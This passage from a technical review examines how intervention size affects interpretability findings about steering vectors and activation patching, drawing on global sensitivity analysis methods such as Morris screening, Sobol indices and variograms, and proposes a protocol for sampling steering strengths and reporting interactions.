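Ma and colleagues also tested smaller interventions by removing only half of each contribution. SAR₁ fell in eight of the nine settings, and the additive model's rank fidelity rose in eight of nine. This is direct evidence that intervention size affects how additive the features look.

For small steps on a smooth curve, halving the step size should cut SAR₁ to about a quarter, because the interactions shrink faster than the separate effects. The cubic example is an exception. Halving the steps from 2 to 1 raises SAR₁ from 3.3% to 5.3%, because a³ shrinks even faster than ab.

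Patching shows a similar dependence on size. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved a head's activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one, its interaction with the rest of the model grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The growth was linear rather than quadratic because they varied only the size of the head's change, while the rest of the model still differed by the full amount between the two prompts.

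The choice of prompts affects how independent the components look. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads twice, once by patching from clean into corrupted prompts and once by patching the other way. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, and at 0.919 when two names were swapped. The correlation fell to 0.509 when the corrupted prompt had no repeated name, and to 0.15 for the same comparison in GPT-2 medium. The last two comparisons involve larger changes, but they also affect different mechanisms, so size may not fully explain the drop.

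Some benchmarks contain few interactions of any size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interactions in 99 of 129 transformers compiled from short programs. A method that ignores interactions could score well on such a benchmark and still fail on a trained language model.

### Combining steering directions

Additive predictions did much worse when Ma and colleagues added directions instead of removing natural contributions. They took 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer with a fixed strength, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They fit the additive and pairwise models on half the combinations and tested them on the other half. The additive model left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained and had a rank fidelity of 0.5874, compared with 39% and 0.7790 for the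 pairwise model.

The two experiments show that adding up separate effects can be adequate for one use of SAE features and poor for another. They don't show that steering always creates more interactions than removal, because the steering test also spread the changes over 16 layers and measured accuracy. Accuracy adds a threshold for each question, since it changes only when a different answer becomes the model's top choice.

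Adding pairwise terms to the model raised rank fidelity in ten of the 14 subject areas, most of all in chemistry, where it went from 0.317 to 0.713. It fell in the other four, including law, where it went from 0.506 to 0.416. The pairwise model has 137 coefficients, and fitting them to 512 combinations may have made some predictions worse. In a test with fewer combinations, the share of variance that the additive model left unexplained rose from 26% with six directions to 79% with 20, though not steadily.

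*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that traits became weaker in the text as researchers steered toward more of them at once. With four traits, most ways of combining the vectors failed to increase the traits or decreased them. The vectors may have interacted, but the size of the intervention is another possible cause. Four vectors of equal length at right angles add up to a step twice as long as one of them, which could push the activation too far. Scaling that step back to the length of one vector would halve each vector's strength. Testing each vector alone, at the strength it has in the combination, would distinguish weaker steering from interaction.

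Letting the strengths vary may reduce the problem. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) trains gates for several steering vectors together, so that each vector's strength depends on the context and accounts for the other vectors. This preserved more of the model's general knowledge than combining the vectors at constant strengths. Because the gates also respond to context, the improvement doesn't measure the effect of interactions alone.

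## Global sensitivity analysis and the size of the step

Engineers and environmental scientists have a similar problem with their computer models. A model of a river basin may have dozens of adjustable inputs, such as how quickly groundwater drains away, and its users need to know which ones matter and which depend on each other. Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues) traces its roots to the statistical design of experiments in the early 20th century. It became a field of its own in the 1970s and 1980s, as computers became widely available.

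Local sensitivity analysis examines one setting of the inputs, much as a gradient describes a network at one natural activation. Global sensitivity analysis varies every input across a range of settings, so its results depend on that range rather than on a single starting point. In several methods, they also depend on a step size.

The function from the previous section, y = b + a³ + ab, is enough to show this. From here on, the inputs a and b are independent and uniformly distributed between −r and r.

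### One input at a time

The simplest test changes one input and holds the others fixed. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a version that moves each input across its full range and plots the output, which reveals curvature and thresholds. When a and b both start at 0, the plots are y = a³ and y = b. Neither contains the term ab, so the test misses the interaction between a and b.

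The values of the fixed inputs matter as well. If a is fixed at −1, the output is b − 1 − b = −1, whatever b is. A researcher who started there would conclude that b has no effect, although near zero b affects the output far more than a does.

### Elementary effects

In 1991, the statistician Max Morris proposed repeating the one-at-a-time test from many random starting points. For input i and a step Δ, the elementary effect is

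EE = [y(x with Δ added to input i) − y(x)] / Δ

Each repetition starts at a random point and changes the inputs one after another without resetting them. With k inputs, k + 1 runs give one elementary effect per input, so R repetitions take R(k + 1) runs. According to *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015), Morris used three or four repetitions, and later researchers have discussed 10 to 50.

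Three numbers summarise the elementary effects of an input. The mean, μ, gives their average direction and size, but it can be zero for an important input because positive and negative effects cancel. For example, if an input raises the output by 3 from half the starting points and lowers it by 3 from the other half, μ is zero, while the mean absolute value, μ*, is 3. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much the effect varies between starting points.

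*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) uses μ* and σ to sort inputs into those with negligible effects, those with large linear effects and no interactions, and those with large effects that are nonlinear or involve interactions. A high σ doesn't distinguish nonlinearity from interaction. In the example, the elementary effect of b is 1 + a. It varies only because b interacts with a, since the output is a straight line in b. The elementary effect of a is

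3a² + 3aΔ + Δ² + b

which varies because of both the cube and the interaction.

This formula contains Δ, so the result for a depends on the step. With r = 1, μ* for b is 1 at any step size. For a it is about 1.15 when the steps are tiny and 0.65 when each step is half the range. A researcher who took tiny steps would rank a above b, and one who took half-range steps would reverse the order, although both used the same method, function and range.

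In practice the steps are often large. *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018) applies the method to a model of blood flow in the lungs, using 50 repetitions and a step of about 53% of each input's range. Kucherenko and Iooss point out in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) that steps comparable to the range can't correctly capture features much narrower than the step. For example, if a step starts on one side of a narrow peak and ends on the other, a researcher could record no effect.

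### Averaging squared slopes

Kucherenko and Iooss survey an alternative that replaces the finite step with the exact slope. The derivative-based global sensitivity measure is the average squared slope over the range:

ν = average of (∂y/∂x)²

Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling. The measure is global because it averages over all settings of all inputs, but each measurement is local.

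Its main advantage is that it needs less computation. Estimating the slopes by taking small steps requires k + 1 runs at each sampled point. Reverse-mode differentiation, the general form of backpropagation, gives all the slopes at a point with at most four to six times the computation of one run, however many inputs there are.

Slopes don't directly give an input's share of the output's variance, but they limit it. For a uniform input with a range of length L, and an output with variance V,

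total share ≤ L²ν / (π²V)

where the total share includes the input's interactions. With r = 0.5, the limit for a is 0.21 and the true share is 0.10, so a researcher could safely treat a as minor. With r = 1, the limit for a is 1.47, which gives no information because no share can exceed 1.

A small ν therefore justifies discarding an input, but a large ν doesn't establish that the input is important. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that for highly nonlinear models, ranking inputs by ν can give a very different order from ranking them by variance. In the example at r = 1, a has the larger ν (2.13, against 1.33 for b), but b has the larger total share (0.76, against 0.43 for a). This happens because a³ is steep only near the ends of the range, and squaring the slope gives those parts extra weight.

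An average squared slope near zero over the whole range rules out a large effect anywhere in it, whereas a zero slope at a single point may only reflect a plateau. But the average has to include enough points on any steep parts, so a narrow threshold is easy to miss.

### Sobol indices

Sensitivity analysis can also divide the variance of the output directly among the inputs. Ilya Sobol set out the full framework in 1993. If the inputs are independent, the output can be written as the sum of its average, a term for each input, a term for each pair of inputs, and so on. These terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output.

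The first-order index is the share of variance due to one input alone:

S = variance of [average of y with the input fixed] / V

The average is over all the other inputs, and the variance is over the values at which the input is fixed. S is the average fraction by which learning the input's true value would reduce the output's variance.

The total-order index adds every interaction that includes the input:

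T = average of [variance of y with all the other inputs fixed] / V

An input's total-order index, T, is the fraction of variance that would remain, on average, if every other input were known. An input with a high first-order index, S, is worth measuring more accurately, and one with a total-order index near zero can safely be fixed anywhere in its range. The difference between T and S is the fraction of variance that comes from the input's interactions with other inputs. An interaction between two inputs counts in both of their total-order indices, so these indices can add up to more than 1.

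In the example, a and b each average zero, so the average of y with b fixed is b, which has variance r²/3. With a fixed, the average is a³, which has variance r⁶/7. The remaining term, ab, has variance (r²/3)² = r⁴/9. For r = 0.5, the three variances are 0.0833, 0.0022 and 0.0069, and dividing each by their sum, 0.0925, gives the shares. For r = 2, the variances are 1.33, 9.14 and 1.78, with a sum of 12.25.

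| r | b alone | a alone | Interaction | Total-order, b | Total-order, a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.89 |

Over the narrow range, b accounts for nearly all the variance, while over the wide range, a accounts for most of it. The ranking reverses at r = 1.24. Both analyses are global and exact, so more runs or a better estimator would not make them agree. A statement such as "a accounts for 75% of the variance" needs to include the range, just as a report of a steering vector's effect needs to include the vector's strength.

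### What the indices cost

Most models are too complicated for exact calculation, so researchers estimate the indices by sampling. To estimate T, they draw a random point, redraw only the input of interest, and compare the outputs:

T = ½ · average of (y before − y after)² / V

Each comparison changes one input from a random starting point, as in Morris's method, but the size of the step is also random. With N starting points and k inputs, this takes N(k + 1) runs.

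N usually has to be large. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, cite a rule of thumb of up to 1,000(k + 2) runs for k inputs. For 12 inputs that is 14,000 runs, which *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) gives as the minimum, about 100 times as many as a basic Morris analysis needs. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, used 65,536 sample points for a small network that predicts diabetes from eight inputs, and judged the method impractical for large image networks.

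An emulator, a fast statistical model fitted to a limited number of runs, can reduce the computation needed. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, tested this on a ten-input model of how materials deform under stress. An emulator fitted to 1,000 runs gave the same first-order and total-order indices as a direct method with two million runs. The direct method was unreliable with only 1,000 runs and outperformed the emulator only after tens of thousands. That model's response was smooth enough for 1,000 runs to capture, but an emulator would miss a narrow threshold if all the runs it was fitted to missed it.

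### Choosing the range

Newman and colleagues applied seven global methods to three simulators: a river-flow model with six inputs, a water-quality model for which they varied 13 inputs, and a crop model for which they varied 12 of about 200. The methods mostly gave similar rankings of the inputs, but the choice of ranges was critical because ranges that are too wide can produce unrealistic outputs and a considerably different ranking.

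The crop model, for example, produced implausibly large leaf areas for some combinations of inputs. The researchers narrowed the input ranges until the leaf areas were acceptable, although leaf area wasn't one of the outputs they wanted to analyse. An interpretability researcher could similarly check whether a steered model still writes fluent text, even when the study is about refusal.

Newman and colleagues also describe a proposal for a sensitivity analysis of the sensitivity analysis. Researchers would collect the ranges used in earlier studies, treat the limits of each range as uncertain, and repeat the analysis with many sampled ranges. A ranking that stayed the same across these repeats would not depend on one person's choice of ranges. Newman and colleagues found too little relevant literature to do this for their own simulators, so they relied on specialists to adjust the ranges.

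### The variogram

Fixing the range leaves the step size open. In 2016, the hydrologists Saman Razavi and Hoshin Gupta proposed measuring sensitivity at many step sizes at once. They borrowed the variogram from spatial statistics, where it describes how different two places tend to be at a given distance. For one input and a step h,

γ(h) = ½ · average of [y(x with h added to the input) − y(x)]²

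The average covers all starting points from which the step stays inside the range. They called the method Variogram Analysis of Response Surfaces (VARS). VARS also includes the integrated variogram, which is the area under γ from zero to a chosen step H. They recommend setting H to 10%, 30% and 50% of the range.

For the example with r = 1, the range has length 2, so these steps are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

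| Step | γ for a | γ for b | Integrated, a | Integrated, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the range | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.0022 | 0.0018 |
| 30% | 0.155 | 0.240 | 0.039 | 0.048 |
| 50% | 0.317 | 0.667 | 0.130 | 0.222 |

The two variograms cross at a step of about 14% of the range, so a looks more important than b at smaller steps and less important at larger ones. A small step in a near the end of its range covers only the steep part of a³. A large step also covers the flat part in the middle, so it has a smaller effect per unit of step. The effect of b per unit of step is 1 + a at every step size.

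*Vectorized Uncertainty Propagation and Input Probability Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) describes the integrated variogram as removing the dependence on scale. The table shows that some dependence remains, because a ranks first when H is 10% of the range and second when H is 30%. The researcher no longer has to choose a single step, but still has to choose H, the largest step included.

### How Morris and Sobol fit in

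Razavi and Gupta (2016), in *A New Framework for Comprehensive, Robust, and Efficient Global Sensitivity Analysis*, state that the Morris and Sobol methods are special cases of their framework. The links are easy to derive for an input that is uniform over a range of length L.

The elementary effect is the change in output divided by the step, so the average squared elementary effect for a step h is

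μ² + σ² = 2γ(h) / h²

As h shrinks to zero, this becomes ν, the average squared slope. Small-step derivative methods are therefore the limit of the variogram near zero.

The total-order index compares the outputs at two random values of the input. Two such values are a distance h apart with probability density 2(L − h)/L², so

T · V = ∫ γ(h) · 2(L − h)/L² dh, from 0 to L

The total-order index is thus a weighted average of the variogram over all possible steps, divided by the output's variance. Large steps contribute most of this average. If an input's effect is linear, the largest contribution comes from steps two thirds as long as the input's range.

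The derivation also shows why the two families can disagree without either being wrong. At r = 1, the derivative measure ranks *a* first because it uses only the start of the variogram, and the total-order index ranks *b* first because it averages over the whole curve.

### Perturbation scale in environmental models

The closest precedent for the problem of choosing a steering strength comes from environmental modelling. In *Insights into sensitivity analysis of Earth and environmental systems models*, Haghnegahdar and Razavi (2017) studied how the step size changes the conclusions of a sensitivity analysis. They define the perturbation scale as the size of the neighbourhood around a point within which a method measures sensitivity, and compare it to the step used to estimate a derivative numerically. They argue that every method, local or global, has such a scale and that researchers commonly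 overlook it.

They used variograms to study several real models of water and land, including the river basin models SWAT and MESH. The choice of scale significantly affected the results, and they concluded that researchers need strategies for dealing with it. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues later cited this work to support a similar warning that the results of derivative-based methods can depend heavily on the perturbation size.

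Haghnegahdar and Razavi describe derivative-based methods such as Morris's as small-scale and Sobol's method as large-scale. The formulas support this for Sobol's method and for methods that use true slopes, but the scale of Morris's method depends on its step size, Δ. The blood-flow study used a step of 53% of the range, while two random draws in a Sobol analysis are on average only a third of the range apart. Researchers need to state the step because readers can't infer the perturbation scale from the method's name.

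The scale doesn't always change the ranking of inputs. Newman and colleagues compared methods including Morris, Sobol and variogram measures, and found generally similar rankings once all the methods used the same ranges. If the output responds nearly linearly to each input, the ranking is the same at every step size. Comparing the rankings at several step sizes can show whether this is the case.

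### The dispute over VARS

Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2021), in *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol’ indices?*, dispute two claims for the variogram method. The first is that it matches intuition better than Sobol’ indices do. Razavi and Gupta had compared two curves with the same variance, one with a single peak and one with several. The curves have equal Sobol’ indices, which Razavi and Gupta considered counterintuitive. By the variogram measure, the curve with several peaks is more sensitive for steps up to 20% of the range.

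Puy and colleagues reply that the answer depends on what "important" means. If the aim is to reduce uncertainty about the output by learning an input's true value, the two inputs are equally important. Sobol indices have a definite meaning for this purpose. It is much less clear what a decision-maker should do with an input that is important when H is 10% of the range but less important when H is 30%.

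This objection is strong when the range represents uncertainty about a fixed quantity, such as the drainage rate of a particular soil. It is weaker when someone plans to change the input by a known amount, because they need the effect of a step of that size, and an index that averages over all steps could mislead them. Puy and colleagues themselves accept that variograms are useful for diagnosing the shape of a model's response.

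They also surveyed 86 studies that had cited the original VARS papers by November 2020. Only 33 had used the method, and 13 of those had Razavi or Gupta as an author. Of the 24 that reported which measures they used, 15 relied on a single summary number, usually one that closely resembles the total-order index.

The second disputed claim is about efficiency. VARS estimates the total-order index with a method called VARS-TO, which adds a covariance term to the variogram so that the result should not depend on the chosen step. Razavi and Gupta reported that it needed 20 to 100 times fewer runs than Sobol's approach. In their most favourable case, a function of six inputs, it ranked the inputs correctly with 60 runs, while Sobol's approach needed more than 6,000.

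That function has no interactions, so a much simpler Sobol formula is enough. Puy and colleagues used it to rank the inputs correctly in 896 runs, which reduced the advantage to a factor of 15. When they measured the average error of the indices instead of the ranking, the Sobol formula was up to 100 times more accurate.

The larger models in Razavi and Gupta's tests do have interactions, but their comparison used one of the least accurate Sobol estimators. Puy and colleagues ran a broader test with Jansen's more accurate one, in 4,096 settings that varied the function, the number of inputs, their distributions and the sample size. The median correlation with the true indices was 0.99 for Jansen's estimator and 0.97 for VARS-TO, which did slightly better only when there were fewer than about 50 runs per input.

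VARS-TO did worst with normally distributed inputs. It samples points at equal intervals along each input's probability scale, from 0 to 1, and converts them to actual values. The top of the scale corresponds to infinity in a normal distribution, so points near it become extreme values that distort the estimate.

The closest thing to a reply is *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, by Razavi, Gupta, Puy, Lo Piano, Saltelli and many others. It presents the variogram approach as one of four families of global methods and says it "can be considered more comprehensive" because it covers a range of perturbation scales. But it also says that researchers in the field tend to define their purpose by the method they use, which is close to Puy and colleagues' point about importance. The paper doesn't address their objections in detail or settle the question of efficiency. The case for examining several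 step sizes rests on what the variogram measures, not on how efficiently VARS-TO estimates a Sobol index.

### When inputs depend on each other

All the Sobol calculations so far assumed independent inputs. If the inputs are correlated, their contributions overlap and their separate variances no longer sum to the output's variance. For example, suppose the output is y = a + b, which has no interaction, and that a and b are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

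| Correlation | First-order, each | Sum of first-order | Total-order, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With a correlation of 0.8, each input alone appears to explain 90% of the variance, because knowing one reveals a lot about the other. Little uncertainty remains about either input once the other is known, so the total-order indices are only 0.1. With a correlation of −0.8, the total-order index exceeds the first-order one by 0.8, so a researcher applying the usual rule would report a large interaction even though the function has none.

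Razavi and colleagues warn that ignoring correlations between inputs can bias or even falsify the results of a sensitivity analysis, although nearly all applications assume there are none. The usual meaning of an interaction can also be criticized even when the inputs are independent. Mazo (2024), in *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis*, argues that interaction indices are hard to interpret and that the standard theory covers only one measure of uncertainty, the variance.

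Someone who controls the inputs can always draw them independently, which makes the formulas valid again. But this produces combinations that may never occur naturally, as patching one coordinate at a time did in Grant and colleagues' disc example. The indices then correctly describe a model's response to artificial conditions, which may not be the conditions of interest.

Another option is to treat correlated inputs as a group. The variance still divides cleanly if the groups are independent of each other, even when the inputs within a group are correlated. But the analysis can't separate the contributions of inputs within a group.

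Shapley values, which come from game theory, do assign a share to each correlated input. The method considers every subset of the other inputs, measures how much more variance the subset explains when the input joins it, and takes a weighted average of these gains. With only two inputs,

share of a = ½ · E(a) + ½ · [1 − E(b)]

where E is the fraction of variance that an input explains on its own. For y = a + b, the share of each input is 0.5 at every correlation in the table. In general the shares add up to 1, because each interaction is divided equally among the inputs involved. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend considering them for dependent inputs, but note that they need many runs or an emulator and can be slow to compute even after the runs are finished.

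Shapley values measure how much of the output's variance an input explains, and an input can explain variance without affecting the output. Suppose the output is y = b, and a has a correlation of 0.8 with b. Then a explains 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance on its own, and its Shapley share is ½ · 0.64 + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.32, even though changing a while holding b fixed would have no effect on y. A share of 32% for a is reasonable if the goal is to predict the output from observations, but wrong if the goal is to intervene on a.

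## How to sample intervention sizes and report interactions

Interpretability researchers have not agreed on a protocol for choosing intervention sizes or measuring interactions. A few studies have applied parts of sensitivity analysis to neural networks, and their results and problems are a reasonable basis for designing a protocol.

### Sensitivity analysis in machine learning

Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Position Paper* that interpreting a machine-learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis. In their view, machine-learning researchers have reinvented some sensitivity analysis methods and overlooked others because they worked apart from that field. For example, the decomposition behind Sobol indices goes back to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding, but many people who use it in machine learning don't know that. Hoshin Gupta, one of the co-authors, also co-invented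 the variogram method.

They recommend two habits from the older field. Its researchers define what "important" means before choosing an index, and they screen many inputs with a method that needs little compute before running a more compute-intensive one on the few that remain.

Most of the applications they list vary a model's inputs or training settings. In 2021, for instance, Fel and colleagues used Sobol indices to measure how important different regions of an image are. A direction inside a network is harder to handle because its definition doesn't specify a range over which to vary it.

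Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, measured how much a driving model's SAE features depend on its camera image. The model also receives an intended route and the car's recent motion, so they combined 9,000 images with three routes and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variance in the features, and its interactions with the other two inputs accounted for another 18.5%. Reporting only the separate effects would have missed more than half of the image's influence.

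### Swapping a component and deleting it

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, adapted the total-order Sobol index to a network's components. They treated each attention block and each feed-forward block as one factor, which gives 24 factors in GPT-2 small. The output Y was the score of the correct answer minus the score of a wrong one. At the last token of each prompt, they either swapped the block's output for its output on another prompt or set it to zero. They chose the other prompt from the ten most similar ones, judged by Y and by how much each layer contributed directly to the answer. For each intervention they computed

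index = average of (Y before − Y after)² / (2 · variance of Y)

which has the same form as the sampling formula for the total-order index. They then subtracted the zeroing index from the swap index. A positive difference means that the wrong content disrupts the answer more than missing content does.

On factual recall, the first feed-forward block ranked first of the 24 by the swap index, 9th by zero ablation, 11th by its direct contribution to the answer's score, and 13th by the improved attribution patching of Kramár and colleagues. In one example, the model correctly completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". After a swap with a prompt about where the Cologne Carnival takes place, "Yahoo" fell from first place to 95th.

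Guo and colleagues also varied what the two prompts had in common. The block's index was 0.214 when both subject and relation differed, 0.172 when the prompts shared a subject, and 0.081 when they shared a relation, such as "is a citizen of". The block therefore seems to carry mainly the relation. An attention block in the tenth layer showed the opposite pattern, with its index falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared a subject.

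They conclude that swapping reveals a role that deletion hides. But their cross-check, which used the same index for three interventions on the same 500 prompt pairs, suggests that this is only part of the explanation.

| Intervention | First feed-forward block | Tenth-layer attention block |
|---|---|---|
| Swap with a similar prompt | 0.170 | 0.038 |
| Replace with the average | 0.103 | 0.027 |
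| Set to zero | 0.078 | 0.009 |

Replacing outputs with their average is also a form of deletion, and it too ranked the first feed-forward block first. The index squares each change, whereas the ordinary zero-ablation ranking, as the paper describes it for a later test, uses the average drop in Y. Increases and decreases cancel in that average but not in the squares, so some of the gap between first and ninth place probably comes from squaring rather than swapping.

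Guo and colleagues kept the highest-ranked blocks and zeroed all the others. The swap ranking gave clearly higher accuracy only when they kept two blocks, with 70.0% compared with 57.4% for the zero-ablation ranking. With four blocks, the figures were 75.4% and 78.0%, and with eight they were 81.6% and 81.4%. The swap ranking preserved more of the original average of Y. With two blocks, it preserved 78.5%, compared with 26.4% for the zero-ablation ranking. With eight, the figures were 76.4% and 63.6%.

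### The gap between this index and a Sobol index

A true total-order index can't exceed 1, so Guo and colleagues treat a larger estimate as a sign that the intervention has produced an off-distribution state. The estimate exceeded 1 for 3 of 72 combinations of block and task, all in the first layer and none on factual recall.

The index exceeds 1 only when the root-mean-square change in Y is more than 1.41 times Y's natural standard deviation, so it does not flag unnatural states with smaller effects. A value above 1 is a useful warning, but lower values are not evidence that the state was natural. For example, replacing the first feed-forward block's output with random noise gave an index of only 0.101.

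Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on the distance between their index and an ideal one, in which the blocks' activations vary independently:

gap ≤ (16Be + 3d) / v

B is the largest possible size of the output, e is the error that arises because the swap doesn't resample the block exactly, d measures how strongly the blocks depend on each other, and v is a lower limit on the output's variance in the ideal case. Choosing similar prompts can reduce e but not d. The upper limit was checked on a small artificial network, but for a language model it could easily be too loose to help. With B = 10, v = 4 and d = 0, an e of just 0.025 makes the upper limit 1, which is uninformative because the number it bounds is always between 0 and 1.

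The measured index probably differs greatly from the ideal index for the first feed-forward block. The ideal index measures the effect of changing one block while every other block's output stays the same, but in the experiment, later blocks respond to the swap. When Guo and colleagues held the late blocks at their original outputs, 82% of the swap's effect (measured by squared changes) disappeared. The measured index correctly describes the effect of a swap, but it is not the block's share of variance in the Sobol sense.

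The method also varies intervention size only through the choice of prompts and does not report interactions separately. A researcher could vary the size by moving the activation only part of the way from its original value to the swapped one.

### A sweep scaled to natural variation

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) control the intervention size when testing whether a model's decisions depend on a protected attribute such as gender. Their method removes an activation's existing component along the gender direction v, measured from a neutral average, and then adds λv. They fit a straight line to the outputs at eleven values of λ from −1 to 1 and use its slope as the model's sensitivity. The model passes the audit if the slope is close enough to zero.

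They set the length of v from a separate collection of texts. For each text, they measured the activation's projection on the direction and scored how strongly the model favoured female over male words. They divided the spread of the projections by the spread of the scores, measuring each spread from the 10th percentile of the male-leaning texts to the 90th percentile of the female-leaning ones. If the projections span 12 units and the scores run from −0.6 to 0.6, v has length 10. The sweep then covers 20 units, while the texts span only 12. The sweep matches the texts' range only if the scores run from −1 to 1.

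The sweep revealed a dependence that a simpler test missed. Changing the stated gender in loan applications changed Llama 3.1 8B's average probability of predicting bad credit by only 0.69 percentage points, but steering gave a slope of −5.11 points, meaning that steering in the female direction lowered the probability. When Cyberey and colleagues gave the applicants names that are almost exclusively male or female, the difference was −4.26 points, close to the steering result.

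The fitted slope summarizes the whole range well only if the response is nearly linear. If steering raises the probability of bad credit by 20λ² points, the probability rises by 20 points at both ends of the range, but the fitted slope is zero and the model passes. Plotting the curve would show this. The plot should also include the unmodified output, because setting λ = 0 in this method removes the activation's gender component instead of leaving the activation unchanged.

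Cyberey and colleagues checked steering for side effects using first-order Sobol indices. They measured how much variables such as credit history and length of employment contributed to the decision, with and without steering. For the five most important variables, steering changed the indices by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. However, because each index is a share of the total variance, the indices would stay the same if steering halved the effect of every variable, even though the total variance would fall to a quarter. Reporting the total variance alongside the indices would show such a change.

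### The question and the unit

A study of directions should start by stating its causal question, including the step size. Joshi and colleagues argue for naming the quantity in advance, and including the step size is an inference from their argument.

Which sensitivity index to use, if any, depends on the research question. Total-order indices show which of ten directions can safely be held fixed, but someone who plans to steer along one direction at one strength needs only the effect at that strength.

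Cyberey and colleagues set step sizes from natural variation. Differences between models and layers suggest that researchers should also report each step as a share of the activation norm. Researchers should measure natural variation on the kind of prompt they will test. If the projection has a standard deviation of 2 on general text but 0.5 on the test prompts, a step of 4 is two standard deviations on general text and eight on the test prompts. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that the texts they used for scaling may not represent the inputs of a real audit.

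### Choosing the range in two steps

It makes sense to find the intervention sizes at which the output breaks down before measuring the effect of interest. No interpretability study has established this as a standard procedure, but Newman and colleagues did something similar with their crop model, narrowing its ranges until its leaf areas were plausible.

The search can be coarse. Testing strengths of 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 natural standard deviations, both positive and negative, plus the unmodified model, takes 13 runs per prompt, or 260 runs for 20 prompts. At each strength, the researcher records a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the behaviour under study, such as the share of coherent responses. The limit might be the largest strength at which at least 95% of responses are coherent. The 95% threshold is arbitrary, so the researcher should fix it before looking at the main results.

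The main experiment then samples more finely below the limit. Discarding incoherent responses one by one is not a good substitute for this limit. In Pinto's study, this left only two of 200 responses at one strength, and those two inverted the fitted curve.

Positive and negative steps may have different limits. Joint steps need their own check because they are longer than the steps that make them up. For example, ten perpendicular steps, each 5% of the norm, combine into a step of 15.8% of the norm. Staying below the limit doesn't guarantee natural processing, since a model can write fluently while using a hidden pathway.

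### Sampling the sizes

Many of the curves in earlier sections bend, level off or change direction, which suggests sampling both signs and several bands of size. One reasonable scheme divides steps into small (below half a natural standard deviation), natural (from half to about two standard deviations) and strong (from there to the limit). If the study is about the model's ordinary behaviour, most of the samples should be in the natural band.

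Dense sampling of natural sizes doesn't make a pooled Sobol index describe them. Suppose an effect is proportional to the step, and a researcher draws 80% of the steps evenly from within ±2 deviations and 20% from between 2 and 8 in either direction. The average squared step is 1.33 in the natural band and 28 in the strong one. The strong steps therefore produce

0.2 · 28 / (0.8 · 1.33 + 0.2 · 28) = 84%

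of the variance, although they make up only a fifth of the sample. A separate set of indices for each range avoids this, but each set needs its own runs.

### Screening first

Scholbeck and colleagues advise screening before running a compute-heavy analysis, and mention Morris's method and averaged derivatives as options that need little compute. For directions, Morris's method with steps of natural size seems safer, because a derivative can miss any effect that starts beyond a plateau, but this preference is an inference.

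Unlike a sweep of each direction alone, a Morris screen changes each direction while the others are at random settings, so it can detect a direction that matters only in combination, like the three attention heads that had almost no effect individually. A few low-ranked directions should still go through to the next stage, to estimate how often the screen misses a direction that matters.

### What joint designs cost

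The table compares designs for ten directions on a single prompt.

| Design | Calculation | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep of each direction at 12 sizes | 10 · 12 + 1 | 121 | Separate response curves |
| Morris screen with 20 trajectories | 20 · (10 + 1) | 220 | Rough ranking |
| First- and total-order indices, N = 512 | 512 · (10 + 2) | 6,144 | Each direction's share, with and without interactions |
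| The same with all pairs, N = 512 | 512 · (2 · 10 + 2) | 11,264 | Also the share of each of 45 pairs |

The Sobol designs start with two independent lists, A and B, each with 512 random settings of the ten step sizes. For each direction, the researcher makes a copy of A with that direction's column taken from B. The copy differs from A only in that direction's step sizes, so comparing the results from these two lists gives the direction's total-order index. Comparing the copy's results with B's gives the first-order index, because that direction's step sizes are the only ones the two lists share. A, B and the ten copies make twelve lists of 512 runs each.

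Measuring interactions between pairs of directions requires ten more lists, each a copy of B with one column from A. The copy of A with column 1 from B and the copy of B with column 2 from A share values only for directions 1 and 2, so the covariance of their outputs gives the variance that the two directions explain together. Subtracting the variance each direction explains alone leaves the interaction.

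These numbers apply to one prompt. If a model can process 100 prompts per second, repeating each design on 100 prompts takes about 4 minutes for the Morris screen, 1.7 hours for the first- and total-order indices, and 3.1 hours if the pairwise indices are added. These times are practical when the output is the score of the next token. Generating a 100-token response takes about 100 times as much sequential computation, and a judge must then rate the response.

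When only the average over prompts matters, the researcher can use far fewer runs by assigning a different prompt to each of the 512 rows and using it for that row in all the lists. Every comparison is then still within one prompt, and 6,144 runs cover 512 prompts. The researcher must also estimate the total variance from within-prompt comparisons, as half the average squared difference between the outputs for A and B. This design can't show how the indices differ from prompt to prompt.

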